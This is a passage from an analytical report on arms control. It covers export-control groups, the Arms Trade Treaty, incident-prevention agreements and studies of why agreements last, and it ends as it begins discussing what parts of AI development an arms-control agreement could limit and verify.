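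Some members now adopt matching controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the United States introduced new controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other technologies. It let companies export many of these items without a licence to countries with equivalent rules, which gave other governments a reason to copy the American rules. According to CSIS, nine European countries, Japan and Australia had already adopted or announced similar controls.

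The EU found another way to avoid the veto. Its common list normally follows decisions by the supplier groups, but in May 2025 its member states agreed to control items that Russia had blocked. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the separate "500 series" that the EU created for these items. Member states agreed on more items in April 2026, including some chips for data centres, and the rules took effect seven months later, on 20 November. That was quicker than at Wassenaar, where adding a technology can take up to three years, although experts had already discussed many of the proposals there. Norway, which is outside the EU, copies the EU list into its own rules.

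A smaller group works well when its members make nearly all of a product. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to take part. But if China can make an equivalent product or buy it elsewhere, the controls mainly reduce the members' sales. They can also look like an attempt to hold back China rather than a rule for everyone. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular countries could weaken the legitimacy of the older groups, and notes that China now uses its own controls on critical minerals to retaliate. American support for the older groups has weakened too. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

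### The Arms Trade Treaty's export test

Governments tried to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus in March 2013, but Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty covers small arms and seven kinds of heavy weapon, including tanks, warships and missiles. It also places some controls on ammunition and parts.

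Article 6 bans certain exports outright. A member may not approve a sale that would break a UN arms embargo or another treaty it has joined. It also may not approve one if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

If Article 6 does not ban the sale, Article 7 requires the exporting government to assess the risks. It must consider whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit or assist terrorism, organised crime, or serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. It must also consider the risk of serious violence against women and children. The government can try to reduce these risks, for example by asking the buyer for guarantees. It must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains, but the treaty does not define "overriding" and leaves the judgement to the exporting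 government.

Britain's sales to Saudi Arabia show how much this kind of test leaves to the exporter's judgment. Britain joined the treaty in 2014 and approved billions of pounds' worth of arms sales to Saudi Arabia after it began bombing Yemen the following year. In 2019 an English court ruled that ministers had failed to assess properly whether past Saudi air strikes had broken the law. The government stopped granting new licences for weapons that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen, reviewed the strikes, and resumed licensing a year later after deciding that any violations were "isolated incidents".

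A Dutch court went further in February 2024 and ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel because of the risk of serious violations in Gaza. The supreme court later left the decision to the government but told it to reassess the licence. Campaigners could sue in both countries, but they cannot usefully do so in many of the treaty's other member states.

Members must also report their arms exports and imports every year. More than four-fifths of those required to report did so for 2015, but the share has been about two-thirds or less in recent years. Some members keep their reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check how they applied the test.

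The treaty's largest gap is in membership. The United States signed in 2013, but President Trump announced in 2019 that it would not join. Russia and India never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. In February 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth put the American share of the world arms market at 43 percent. Together with Russia's and Israel's shares, that probably puts well over half of the trade outside the treaty.

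Comparing members' exports before and after they joined the Arms Trade Treaty would not reliably show its effect. EU countries had already adopted similar export rules in 2008, so joining required little change. Arms sales also rise and fall with wars and with deliveries of weapons ordered years earlier. China is a better test because it joined in 2020 without such rules. In 2023 the UN human rights expert Tom Andrews reported that Chinese entities, some of them state-owned, had shipped $267 million of arms and related goods to Myanmar since the army seized power there in 2021. Some of these may have been ordered before China joined, but there is little sign that joining changed China's policy towards Myanmar's army.

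### Do supply controls only buy time?

Sceptics say that determined buyers eventually find another seller or learn to make the weapon themselves. The chance of finding another seller rises with the number of suppliers. If each supplier independently refuses a particular buyer nine times out of ten, the chance that all of them refuse is 81 percent (0.9²) with two suppliers and about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) with ten. Supplier groups try to improve these odds by having their members refuse together, but one willing seller outside the group can still supply the buyer.

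Drones have followed this pattern. Turkey belongs to the MTCR but has sold its Bayraktar TB2 widely, because the drone carries only about 150 kg and falls outside Category I. Iran's Shahed-136 carries a warhead of about 50 kg and uses many ordinary commercial parts. Iran supplied it to Russia in 2022, and Russia now makes its own version in large numbers. By the time the United States relaxed its rules, most buyers could already get an armed drone elsewhere, though often a less capable one.

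Rocket technology has spread more slowly. In 1993 American pressure led Russia to cancel plans to teach India how to make an advanced rocket engine that uses very cold liquid fuel, and India did not successfully fly its own until 2014. The controls delayed the engine by about two decades, but it was for space launches and is poorly suited to missiles. In the meantime India developed long-range solid-fuel missiles, which the controls were supposed to prevent.

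A delay can still give a government time to change its mind. Argentina cancelled the Condor under a president who cared more about good relations with the United States than about the missile, and it joined the MTCR in 1993. It has not built another missile of that kind since.

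## Do agreements that only reduce the risk of accidents last longer?

Some agreements set no limits on weapons and only govern how armed forces behave near each other or what they announce in advance. The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement, although New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, has expired. But both have left the Open Skies Treaty, and China has cut off military talks with the United States during political disputes.

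### Warning the other side

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 deals with the danger that one side will mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to guard their nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use. Each must tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning system that could create such a risk, and announce missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

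In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, which exchange routine notices in a fixed format. Leaders have a separate hotline for crises. A 1988 agreement extended launch notices to all long-range ballistic missiles launched from land or submarines, wherever they fly. The launching country must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and area of impact.

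A launch notice only helps if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from a submarine. Their alert activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before officers concluded that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

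Governments adopted the Hague Code of Conduct in 2002 to get more countries to give notice of launches. Its members make a political rather than legal promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) counts 145 members but notes that the code sets no deadline for notices and does not firmly define which launches they must cover. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan do not take part, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026).

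China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific on 6 July 2026 and told several countries only hours beforehand. The next month the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. China replied that it had not joined the code and had given notice as a gesture of goodwill, as reported in Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026).

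### Rules for warships that meet

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and some captains deliberately cut across the other side's path. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staff negotiated the agreement in only two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 has a few practical rules:

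| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ships near each other | Stay well clear and signal intended manoeuvres |
| Ships watching another ship | Keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and do not hinder it |
| Weapons | Do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships |
| Aircraft | Do not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them |
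| Dangerous exercises | Warn other ships and aircraft, usually three to five days ahead |

The two navies also drew up special signals so captains could explain what they were doing without sharing a language. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships. The navies discussed fixed minimum distances but never agreed on any. There are no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on leaving them out.

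The agreement provides no penalties. When one navy thinks the other has broken a rule, it complains through the naval attachés, and officers from both sides meet each year to review incidents.

The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviet Union might call a postponement a breach. The American delegation went to Moscow on time but declined the more lavish social events.

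### Did the rules prevent incidents?

The number of incidents "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016). This is an American judgement, and no neutral body kept a count. Incidents were recorded only if an officer thought them dangerous enough to report. The agreement gave officers more reason to report, because a complaint could now lead to a correction. The recorded fall may therefore understate the real one.

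Incidents might have fallen even without the agreement, because American forces left Vietnam in 1973 and relations with Moscow had improved. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the naval historian David Winkler attributed the incidents of the 1960s to the growth of the Soviet navy and American involvement in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets close together. But the Soviet navy kept growing, and during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet squadrons shadowed each other in the Mediterranean without a serious collision.

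Responses to individual complaints are better evidence that the agreement worked. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the American fleet commander said the harassment stopped. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said that year that the Soviet navy had dropped other practices after annual reviews. He also said American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

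The agreement does not settle where warships may go. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron*, which had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. The Soviet Union considered these its territorial waters, where the agreement does not apply.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has not ended dangerous flying. In April 2016 Russian jets repeatedly flew close to the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and an American official estimated that one passed about 30 feet away. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the two navies reaffirmed the agreement two months later. In March 2023, the United States said a Russian fighter had hit an American drone over the Black Sea, but Russia denied any contact.

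### What still worked in 2026

Russia tested its new Sarmat missile on 12 May 2026, three months after New START expired. The Kremlin said it had notified the United States beforehand. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Missile nucléaire Sarmat* (2026), the notice went through the Russian risk reduction centre, which handles such messages automatically. In August, Russia's foreign ministry said the two countries were still giving each other launch notices, according to the Russian state outlet RT.

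| Agreement | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement | In force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | In force; last confirmed annual review in May 2021 |
| Risk reduction centres | Working |
| 1988 launch notifications | Working in both directions |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Working, without China |
| Open Skies Treaty | In force, without the United States and Russia |
| US–China maritime talks | Working; met in May |

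The last confirmed Incidents at Sea review took place in Moscow in 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The navies had skipped the 2020 review because of the pandemic. If they have not met since 2021, the rules still apply, but the navies have lost the forum that made complaints effective.

Broader talks have been easier to break off than automatic notices. High-level military communications between the United States and Russia stopped in late 2021, and the two governments agreed to restore them only in February 2026, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). Their dialogue on strategic stability ended after three meetings, when Russia invaded Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the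 United States and China last held talks on limiting nuclear weapons in November 2023, though their officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American claims about Chinese nuclear testing.

### Why Open Skies lost its main members

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at 72 hours' notice. Observers from the host country fly along, and any member can obtain copies of the photographs, which are sharp enough to distinguish a tank from a truck. Members carried out more than 1,500 flights.

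The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the borders of two breakaway regions of Georgia, and it withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass photographs of its territory to the United States. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left in December 2021.

American satellites already took better pictures than the Open Skies aircraft, so the United States gained less from the flights than allies with few satellites of their own. Russian aircraft could also photograph American bases, and an observation flight may reveal something the host wants to hide. Launch notices do not carry this security risk, because a rival learns little from them that its satellites would not soon detect. Some American critics thought Russia was getting more out of the treaty.

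### Why similar rules worked less well with China

The United States and China signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It adopted many provisions of the 1972 agreement, including private annual talks, but left out the special signals, according to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The two defence ministries added detailed rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015.

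Dangerous encounters continued. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years combined. China objects to the American surveillance flights themselves, which it sees as the provocation.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted similar freedoms at sea, which is the main difference from the United States and China. Both sent fleets around the world and wanted to watch each other's ships without being rammed. China mostly meets American forces near its own coast, and it claims a right to restrict foreign military surveillance within 200 nautical miles. The United States says those waters are open to everyone. If China harasses a surveillance ship to make it leave, rules that make surveillance safer work against its aim. The Soviet Union behaved in much the same way off Crimea in 1988.

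*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an article opposing a U.S.-China agreement modeled more closely on the 1972 U.S.-Soviet one, also stresses that the Soviet navy was a global force, unlike China's. That difference is smaller now that China's navy operates much farther from home, and China may come to value the rules more as foreign forces watch its ships abroad.

Rules for navies also don't cover some of the vessels involved. In 2009 five Chinese vessels, including two fishing trawlers, surrounded the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*. The 1972 agreement worked partly because an admiral could order captains to stop, but a navy has less direct control over fishing crews.

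The talks depended on politics. China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The working group did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024 (Clark, 2024, *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*). During that gap, in February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. American diplomats had also struggled to reach Chinese officials in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane.

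American officials reported far fewer risky intercepts after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. The drop began before the maritime talks resumed, and the rules had not changed, so orders from Chinese leaders are the more likely cause.

Since then the talks have been steadier. In November 2024 the maritime meeting went ahead even though China refused a meeting of defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese research site on the South China Sea, attributes this to the agreement's flexible, non-binding structure and its low political level. The working group met again in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). But Politico, quoted in the American military magazine The Watch, reported that the talks up to April 2025 had not produced a reliable link for a crisis.

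### Do these agreements make risky behaviour cheaper?

Supporters say that agreements on accidents last because each side gives up little and both benefit. The 41 governments that asked for launch notices in August 2026 argued that such notices do not constrain anyone's military development (Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). A notice protects both the sender and the receiver, because neither wants a test to set off a war.

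In the tariff model described earlier, an agreement holds if the punishment for cheating outweighs the gain. A country gains almost nothing by hiding a missile test that satellites will see, so agreements to announce launches need little threat of punishment. A navy can gain more from harassing ships, for example by driving away a spy ship, so rules against harassment depend more on each navy's ability to respond in kind. The United States and the Soviet Union could both do this, but China has had fewer ships near American coasts for the United States to harass in return.

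Agreements that require little of states do not always last. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, warns that informal measures are less durable than treaties because states can easily reverse or ignore them. China, for example, stopped its military talks with the United States for more than a year. But because the talks were informal, the two militaries could resume them without negotiating a new agreement, whereas Washington and Moscow would have to negotiate one to restore New START's limits.

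Critics object that making encounters safer may encourage more of them. Chinese officials have reportedly compared American proposals for crisis measures to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. Suppose two navies have 200 close encounters a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. They can expect an average of one collision every five years. If new rules halve the risk per encounter but the navies respond by doubling the number of encounters, the expected rate of collisions stays the same.

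No public count of all American and Soviet encounters exists to test whether the Incidents at Sea Agreement encouraged captains to take more risks. Close shadowing was already common before the agreement was signed in 1972, so the agreement did not create it. Rules of conduct are also less open to this objection than hotlines are. The agreement forbids mock attacks and other dangerous manoeuvres, so a captain who behaves more aggressively because he feels safer is likely to break it. A hotline does not restrict conduct, and a government that expects it to work may take more risks, believing it can explain itself afterwards, in which case an unanswered call will mean that the hotline has made the crisis worse.

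## What separates the agreements that held from those that failed?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has no inspectors or penalties, yet it has outlasted every cap on American and Russian missiles, including New START, which had detailed inspections but has expired. Researchers have compared dozens of agreements to find which features are associated with success, but they define success differently. Some ask whether an agreement changed what states built or did, some how long it lasted, and some whether its members stayed at peace. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles but collapsed after 31 years, so it can count as a great success by the first measure and a partial failure by the second.

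### Judging the weapon and the rule

Two American law professors, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, each listed features that make a weapon easier or harder to control. Watts identified six, and Crootof, who studied only bans, identified eight. Scharre and Lamberth built their own criteria on these lists.

| Question | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| How useful is the weapon? | Effectiveness; how widely armies have deployed it | Proven usefulness; whether anything else can do the same job | Military value |
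| How objectionable is it? | Wounds that military doctors cannot treat; threat to the existing order; notoriety | Unnecessary suffering; harm to civilians; public campaigns | Perceived horribleness |
| Is it new? | Novelty, with mixed results | – | – |
| Is the rule workable? | – | A narrow, clear ban; an earlier rule on the same weapon | Clarity; ability to comply; ability to verify |
| Who has to join? | – | How many countries support the ban, and which ones | Number of states needed |

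Both professors think a weapon's effectiveness matters most. Scharre and Lamberth agree, but weigh it against how horrible the weapon seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Gas has some military value, since it forces enemy soldiers into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most states have still given it up because they judge that this advantage does not outweigh the suffering and the risk of retaliation.

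Agreements can also fail because they are too hard to comply with. Between the world wars, governments agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. To do this, the submarine had to surface, where even a lightly armed ship could sink it. In the Second World War, submarine commanders soon stopped following the rule.

These criteria explain past cases better than they predict new ones. Nobody has a way to measure how horrible a weapon is, so a researcher who already knows that a ban succeeded can usually find something horrible about the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth also admit that governments are not always logical in judging this. For example, police forces and private owners use expanding bullets that many armies have renounced as inhumane.

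### Twenty-two European agreements

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) takes a more systematic approach, comparing 22 agreements between rivals since the First World War, from the demilitarisation of the Åland Islands in the Baltic to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. Only two of them, the INF and CFE treaties, are also among the 26 agreements listed at the start.

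Lippert scored each agreement from 0 for failure to 1 for success, based on how long it lasted, whether the parties still carry it out, and whether they went to war and why. Thirteen scored 1, four scored 0 and five fell in between. He also recorded whether each agreement involved rival great powers, limited the size of a country's forces, demilitarised a particular area, or had an outside body help carry it out ("delegation").

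He analysed the scores with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for studying up to a few dozen cases. Researchers group the cases that share a combination of features and check whether they had the same outcome. They do not estimate the separate effect of each feature, because a feature may matter only in combination with others. "Consistency" measures how reliably a combination is associated with an outcome, and "coverage" measures how much of that outcome the combination accounts for.

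For example, four entries combined rival great powers and national limits with no demilitarised area and no delegation. They were the London naval treaties of the 1930s, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, INF and CFE. Their success scores were 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so their failure scores were 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.6. The consistency of this combination with failure is the average,

(1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.75

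The failure scores of all 22 agreements add up to 6.8, so the coverage is 3 ÷ 6.8, or 44 percent.

A simpler count from Lippert's scores gives the share of agreements that succeeded fully:

| | Rival great powers | No rival great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on national forces | 2 of 8 | 1 of 1 |
| No such limits | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 |

The two successes in the top left are the peace settlements after the Second World War and the 1990 treaty on German unification. Lippert says the post-war settlements succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control.

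These results help show whether limits on numbers are fragile in general or only between Washington and Moscow, which the list of 26 leaves open. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s involved other great powers and also broke down, so the problem is wider than one relationship. The only agreement in the study that limited national forces without great-power rivalry, the 1996 agreement among the former Yugoslav states, has held. One case is too few to show that number limits work well between smaller countries.

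Lippert also expected delegation to help agreements between great powers succeed, but his calculations did not confirm this. The ceasefire agreements for Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine (the Minsk agreements) had identical features, including an outside body to monitor them. He scored the Kosovo and Georgia agreements 1 and the Minsk agreements 0. He attributes the difference to Russia caring much more about Ukraine, which none of his four features measures.

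The Georgian score also depends heavily on how success is defined. The 2008 ceasefire required Russian forces to return to their pre-war positions. Fighting has not resumed, but Russia still keeps troops in two breakaway regions. A researcher who scored compliance would have given this agreement a much lower mark.

### Do broad agreements last longer?

In *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, Nelson (2013) assembled 43 cases from 1945 to 2010, all involving the United States. Unlike most researchers, she included negotiations that produced no agreement, such as the 1986 Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. She coded how the negotiations went, what the parties agreed and how long each agreement lasted.

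Nelson argues that negotiators who worry about being cheated try to limit their losses by keeping an agreement narrow and short-term. Such agreements are easier to sign but do not last. Broader agreements survive longer, in her view, especially if they include inspections and information exchanges that help governments cope with surprises. She contrasts SALT I, which was narrow and lasted five years, with the broader CFE Treaty.

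CFE looks like a weaker example because Russia had already suspended it when Nelson praised its durability, but the treaty still worked for much longer than SALT I. Several narrow agreements have also lasted for decades, including the Seabed Treaty and both accident agreements. A narrow agreement may be short-lived mainly when it caps weapons that both sides are still improving.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied why states choose short agreements, using a sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Nelson reports that Koremenos (2005) found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to choose a fixed term with a chance to renegotiate. In a 2018 article, the political scientist Sarah Kreps asked why some arms control agreements require intrusive verification and others require very little.

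Selection bias is therefore a problem here too. If governments choose short terms and strict inspections when they trust each other least, agreements with those features will often fail, even if the features help them last.

### Value, bans and membership

Low military value is the best-supported explanation for why agreements hold. The strongest example is ENMOD, whose vague rule has held for a weapon of little use. But states sometimes limit weapons they value highly. Under START I, the United States and Russia cut the long-range warheads on which their security rested. A weapon's value can also change. Finland gave up mines when a Russian attack seemed unlikely and wanted them back once an attack seemed more likely.

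Scharre and Lamberth also argue that total bans work better than rules on use. They wrote in 2022 that complete bans on mines, cluster munitions, exploding bullets, blinding lasers, and chemical and biological weapons had "largely been successful". The contrast between the laser ban and the 1980 rules on mines supports their argument.

The record since then is less favourable. There have been eight withdrawals from four multilateral agreements: five from the mine ban, one from the cluster munitions ban, Russia's from CFE and Saudi Arabia's from the Moon Agreement. The mine ban lost only about 3 percent of its members, but they were among those with the strongest reasons to want mines.

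Scharre and Lamberth's criteria can explain these losses. They think states keep their promises mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind if they break them. Russia never joined the mine ban, so Finland's restraint did not lead Russia to give up mines too. Because the ban allows no exceptions, a country that wants mines for one stretch of border has to leave the treaty. The five states that left are still bound by the 1996 rules on how armies may use mines. A total ban does not guarantee compliance either, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

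Agreements are easier to reach with fewer parties, but those between Washington and Moscow have survived much less often than those with wider membership. In a study of 23 international negotiations that Nelson summarises, Daniel Druckman found that talks between two countries were more likely to end in a treaty than talks among many, though only three of his cases concerned arms control.

Counting which agreements survived makes this difference look much larger than it is, because a two-party agreement ends when either party leaves, while a treaty with 160 members can lose five and stay in force. Comparing withdrawals per party per year is fairer. The nine Washington–Moscow agreements that took effect were in force for about 250 years in total, or 500 party-years counting each party separately. They had two withdrawals, or one every 250 party-years. The mine ban has had five in roughly 4,000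 party-years, or one every 800. The mine ban's rate is still lower, but many of its members had little use for mines anyway.

### Inspection, legal force and exit clauses

Inspection helped most where governments had to destroy weapons in front of one another, as with the INF missiles and the chemical stockpiles. It did not keep INF, CFE or New START from failing, and the laser and seabed bans have held with almost no inspection. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states need some way to see what others are doing, whether by satellite or by watching a shipyard in plain view.

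They also find that legal status has "little to no bearing" on success. The best evidence is the voluntary Australia Group and the promises that Bush and Gorbachev made in 1991 to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons.

But the missile export regime suggests that law can matter. The United States could reinterpret the regime's rules on drones without leaving the group, whereas a government that wants to leave a treaty usually has to give notice and state its reasons, which at least warns the others. Legal duties with deadlines also seem to have helped get mines and chemical weapons destroyed.

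Exit clauses are a weak explanation for failure because almost all these treaties have one. The United States used such clauses to leave the ABM and INF treaties. But the NPT, the Seabed Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have them too, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from any of the three.

An agreement may be more likely to last if it renews automatically. New START was set to end unless the two governments negotiated something new, while the Incidents at Sea Agreement renews every three years unless one side gives notice. Automatic renewal makes the naval agreement easy to keep when relations are bad, but a government would be less willing to accept it for a cap on its main weapons.

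### After detection

In 1961 Fred Iklé, who later headed the US arms control agency, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" He pointed out that governments put great effort into detecting violations and much less into deciding how to respond.

If a cheater has a 90 percent chance of being caught and a one-in-three chance of being punished once caught, the overall chance of punishment is 30 percent. Perfect detection would raise that only to 33 percent, while doubling the chance of punishing a caught cheater would raise it to 60 percent.

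In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), Koch, Scheber and Guthe asked the same 12 questions about German rearmament after the First World War, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea from 1992 to 2009. They wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that also published Dodge's criticism of arms control. The questions covered the violator's motives, how easy the weapons were to hide, and how other governments responded.

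Fear of the consequences did not prevent the violation in any of the four cases. The Soviet planners of the Krasnoyarsk radar expected the United States to find it quickly but to treat the violation as a technicality. Krasnoyarsk was the only one of the four violations that ended peacefully. The United States offered no specific reward and threatened no specific penalty, but it kept up its demand until Gorbachev gave way.

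Koch and colleagues think the most important factor may be which side cares more about the outcome. Germany in the 1920s wanted to become a great power again, while Britain and France grew tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles and disagreed about how strict to be. Germany complied more when Britain and France acted together and threatened to occupy its territory or prolong an occupation. Saddam Hussein and North Korea's leaders believed their survival was at stake, and few of the governments opposing them cared as much.

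The threat of force worked better than limited strikes. Iraq cooperated less with inspectors after American and British bombing in 1998, but more when threatened with a full invasion in late 2002. Iran also cooperated less after the 2025 bombing. Economic sanctions hurt Iraq and North Korea badly, but Security Council members that bought from Iraq wanted to relax the sanctions on it, and China did not strictly enforce the sanctions on North Korea.

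Some of the study's broader lessons have weaker support. All four cases are violations, as the study acknowledges, so they cannot show how often the fear of punishment stops a government from cheating. Victors imposed the limits on Germany and Iraq, which makes those cases poor guides to agreements that states accept freely. The study also concludes that two-party agreements are easier to enforce, but only Krasnoyarsk supports this. Russia's 9M729 missile is a counterexample, because Washington never got Russia to remove it.

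The threat of retaliation in kind can also prevent violations. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 ban on using gas, they declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Scharre and Lamberth note that Germany murdered millions of people with gas in the Second World War but never used it against armies that could retaliate with their own. This threat was also absent in Syria, where Assad used gas against people who had none.

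Retaliation in kind is awkward in peacetime. If one side builds a banned missile, the other can match it only by breaking or leaving the treaty, which may be what the violator wants. In a treaty with many members, the matching weapons would also threaten countries that have done nothing wrong.

### How agreements ended

Of the 26 agreements, six have ended and CFE is dormant. The table sorts these seven by the formal step that ended them or left them dormant. It also lists agreements that had the same problem but remained in force, at least for a time. SORT has its own row because New START replaced it.

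| Form of ending | Finished an agreement | Damaged one that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 0 | 6: ABM, INF, NPT, mine ban, biological and chemical bans |
| Exit | 2: ABM, INF | 5: NPT, mine ban, cluster munitions, Open Skies, Moon Agreement |
| Lapse | 3: SALT I, START I, New START | – |
| Suspension | 1: CFE | 2: New START, mine ban |
| Replacement | 1: SORT | – |
| Technology that escaped the definitions | 0 | 2: New START, missile export regime |

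Some of these entries are open to dispute. Russia denies breaching INF, and CFE could count as an exit because Russia suspended it and then withdrew 16 years later. The way an agreement formally ended may also differ from the reason it failed, as with New START, which expired amid hostility over Ukraine.

No agreement in the table ended solely because of a breach. Four of the six that were seriously breached are still in force. The United States left the other two, and it left the ABM Treaty for reasons unrelated to the breach. Nelson likewise observes that treaties often survive violations. Members may prefer a treaty that has been violated to no treaty, particularly if the violator is only one of 190 parties.

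New technology did more harm when it gave governments a reason to leave an agreement than when it fell outside the agreement's definitions. Existing limits did not cover small armed drones or Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither weapon ended an agreement. The ABM Treaty ended because the United States wanted missile defences and withdrew.

### What 26 cases cannot show

The six claims tested above concern military value, total bans, the number of parties, inspection, legal status and exit clauses. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, more than twice the number of agreements. Even Lippert's four features allow 16 combinations, and his 22 cases cover only nine, so there is no way to observe how agreements with the other seven would fare.

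The cases also influenced one another. Negotiators based New START on START I, and the campaign against cluster munitions built on the mine ban. The United States and Russia were the main parties to all seven agreements that ended or went dormant, so a single decline in their relations could have damaged several at once. These seven endings are therefore much weaker evidence than seven unrelated failures would be.

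The list leaves out rivals who never reached an agreement. In *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, Bonin (2016) applies Lippert's method to pairs of nuclear-armed rivals and argues that whether they accept limits at all depends on the balance between their forces, how hostile they are, and whether they think about nuclear weapons in similar ways. If he is right, agreements exist mainly where conditions were already favourable, and their record may make success look more likely than it is for rivals such as the United States and China.

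Comparing countries within one treaty avoids some of these problems. Norway and Finland both border Russia, and both accepted the same mine ban with the same exit clause. Of the two, only Finland left, so the treaty's wording cannot explain the difference.

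## How far does the record apply to artificial intelligence?

Finland and Norway knew exactly what the mine ban covered when they made different choices about it, but negotiators of an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would first have to decide what to limit. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and both armies and businesses use it widely. But an agreement could cover only some parts of AI, and some parts are much easier to check than others.

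Developers make an AI model by training it. Thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. This can take months in a large data centre. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run it.

### Four things to limit

| Object | Military value | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely used | How a rival could check |
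|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | High, because other uses depend on them | Rarely; the chips are the same | Very widely | Satellites for large sites, sales records, inspections |
| Training runs | High | Rarely, since one model can do both kinds of work | The largest are in a few companies | Records from the chips; mostly untested |
| Trained models | High | Rarely | Very widely | Almost no way to find hidden copies |
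| Particular military uses | Low for launching nuclear weapons, high for drones | The use is military, but human control is hard to see | Varies | Mostly spies and evidence from the battlefield |

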